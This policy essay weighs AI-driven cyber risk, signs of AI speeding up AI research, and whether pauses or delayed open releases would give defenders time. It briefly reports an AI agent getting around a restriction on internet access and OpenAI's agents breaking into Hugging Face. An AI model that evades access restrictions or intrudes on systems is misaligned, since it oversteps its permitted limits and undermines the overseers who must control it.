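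The window Lambert described closed between August and October. In the second half of October, critical flaws in widely used software came to light so quickly that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real. Emergency responders were badly stretched, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system was working. He is more cautious about a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month, because that industry has always had large thefts.

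At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The repairs were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. For those flaws, the defenders' window had shrunk to the time between writing a repair and shipping it.

Klarich's timing therefore looks reasonable, but his claim was vague. A wave of disclosures shows that people, many of them defenders, are finding flaws. Mosk's count of flaws exploited at the Glasswing firms had not clearly risen by October, and Google's November findings concerned only some attackers. AI-driven attacks were happening by the autumn, but nobody had shown that they were the norm.

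R&D World also reports Palo Alto's finding that some intruders now start stealing data 39 seconds after they first gain access, which is faster than any patch can arrive. Grant Bourzikas, Cloudflare's chief security officer, warned that companies trying to patch within two hours would skip the tests that stop a repair from causing a worse fault. He would spend the time dividing networks into sections, so that an intruder who gets through one flaw can't reach everything else. This defence doesn't depend on patching every flaw before attackers use it.

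### Whether the crunch has begun

The second clock starts when AI greatly speeds up AI research, which is hard for outsiders to detect. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that ordinary tests would not settle whether this had happened, because models keep reaching the top score and researchers keep having to write harder tests. She would like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since the work can only go so fast while people have to approve every change. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster, but it would come late.

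Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But the same month it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

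These statements fit together better than they seem to. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the research and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then becomes

1 / (1 − x)

times as fast. At 26% that is only 1.35 times. AI has to take over half the work before the pace doubles, but at 90% the pace is ten times the original. The real effect differs, because AI also helps with the work that people lead and needs time for its own. But the shape of the formula is a reason not to take much comfort from Anthropic's finding. A company might see no doubling until AI does half the work, and then see several doublings soon afterwards.

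The figures also come from one company, which used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. Impressions of speed can mislead. Cotra mentions an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI, in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI. She didn't expect that to remain true, and the tools have improved greatly since. But a company whose AI writes most of its code may not be much faster. On the evidence from September, AI was doing a fast-growing share of the work, but the crunch in Cotra's sense had not begun.

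### If AI is a normal technology

Some people expect no such crunch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the use of those products. Use grows slowly because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Organisations are also most cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous.

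Cotra describes a similar argument among economists. Skeptics of explosive growth point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, with no visible jump from electricity, radio or computers. Those who expect explosive growth look at a longer period. Growth may have been about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, so it has sped up greatly before, and it might again if AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots. Each side can also discount the other's case, the skeptics because they have heard many predictions of a revolution that never came, and their opponents because they have heard of many bottlenecks that slowed growth without stopping it.

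According to Cotra, people who want to accelerate AI often think its benefits would take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35. Those who fear an explosion expect one to five years, or less, and would like ten. The two groups' preferred timelines are closer than their forecasts, and they push in opposite directions mostly because their forecasts differ.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the second clock has decades left, and defenders can adapt much as they did to cars. The number of exploited flaws stayed flat in 2026, which fits their view, because attackers also need time to adopt new tools. But slow adoption makes the first clock harder to beat, because open-weight models follow the leading models within months, however long a hospital takes to buy and install a defence. Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the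 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about the risk of losing control of AI, but less so for organisations that are late to adopt new technology.

### Stretching one year into ten

Cotra would like to spread a crunch over 10 or 20 years, with ability rising slowly so that defenders meet each level before the next one arrives. She doesn't want the world to stop for ten years and then start again, because that would probably end in a jump in ability.

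She treats a pause as a matter of degree. By default, almost all AI labour in a crunch would go into making better AI, and in a complete stop none would. Anything in between is possible, including many small pauses. She would accept some further progress if, for example, it made AI much better at biodefence without making it uncontrollable. In her view, the purpose of a pause is to give people time to build protection with the AI they already have.

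Amodei has a shorter delay in mind, an "extra year or two". He proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators in the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on people who have not agreed to them.

Even one extra year could determine whether a defence is ready in time. The defence in the earlier example took 14.4 months with faster research, so it would miss a 12-month window by more than two months but be ready almost ten months before the end of a 24-month window.

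The pauses that companies made in 2026 were much shorter. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools until it had better safeguards. It also shelved a model release planned for October.

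These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when its own systems misbehave. But each company paused to contain its own models, not to give hospitals or vaccine makers more time. Two weeks is also only about 4% of a year.

### When a delay helps defenders

A delay can move the date when defenders get a tool, the date when attackers get it, or both. Suppose a company will finish a new model in month 0 and its closest rival is two months behind. Suppose also that attackers get an equivalent open-weight model six months after the first closed one. Defenders get the first closed model immediately and need nine months to build their defence. The last column shows what happens if they can use the delay to start work that doesn't require the model.

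| What is delayed | Defenders get the model | Attackers get it | Margin | Margin with early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 0 | Month 6 | −3 months | −3 months |
| Open release, by four months | Month 0 | Month 10 | +1 month | +1 month |
| Training at every company, by four months | Month 4 | Month 10 | −3 months | +1 month |
| Training at the leading company only, by four months | Month 2 | Month 8 | −3 months | −1 month |

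Holding back open release helps defenders directly. A pause in training delays both sides equally, so it helps only if defenders use the time. If the leader pauses alone, its rival reaches the capability first and half the delay is lost. The rival may also be less willing to share its model with defenders, which would make the outcome in the last row worse.

Current rules cover only some of the relevant developers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones. The review could therefore delay closed models, which companies can still monitor, but not open models, which they can't. Restricting open models has a drawback too, because defenders use them. Hugging Face, for example, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

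Defenders find it at least as hard to use extra time as to get it. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, as long as AISI's longest estimate for July, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Another four months would have helped them far more if somebody had also paid people to do the repairs.

### Those who reject slowing down

President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI and that the United States would not slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent if each company can judge its own model, but it doesn't address harm from all the companies' models combined or from a rival with lower standards.

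The most common objection concerns China. Lawfare warns that requiring licences for new models could weaken American industry against Chinese competitors, especially if officials use unclear standards and reward companies they like. The lag between the leading models and the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, gives a rough estimate of how long the leaders could pause before the followers caught up. If the lag is four months, they could pause for about four months, or might have a little longer if the followers depend on copying new American models, because there would be none to copy.

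A treaty can slow the spread of a technology without stopping it. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would not restrain AI. In 1963, however, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than 60 years later there are nine. The treaty was only one of the reasons, but a similar delay would help defenders greatly in a short crunch.

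A better objection is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which could be tracked to enforce the nuclear treaty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with uranium to track, enforcement took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. This is a strong argument against trying to permanently stop a given AI capability from spreading. It applies less to the most advanced training, which still needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in a few places. Toner thinks controls on those chips are much more realistic, and that features built into them might one day help the United States and China check that the other is keeping an agreement.

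Lawfare adds that a government which only reviews models before release will miss risks from models that companies use internally. In a crunch, a company might use its most powerful AI for months to improve the next one before giving any customer access to the current model. Delaying the release would then give outsiders more time, but AI development would continue inside the company.
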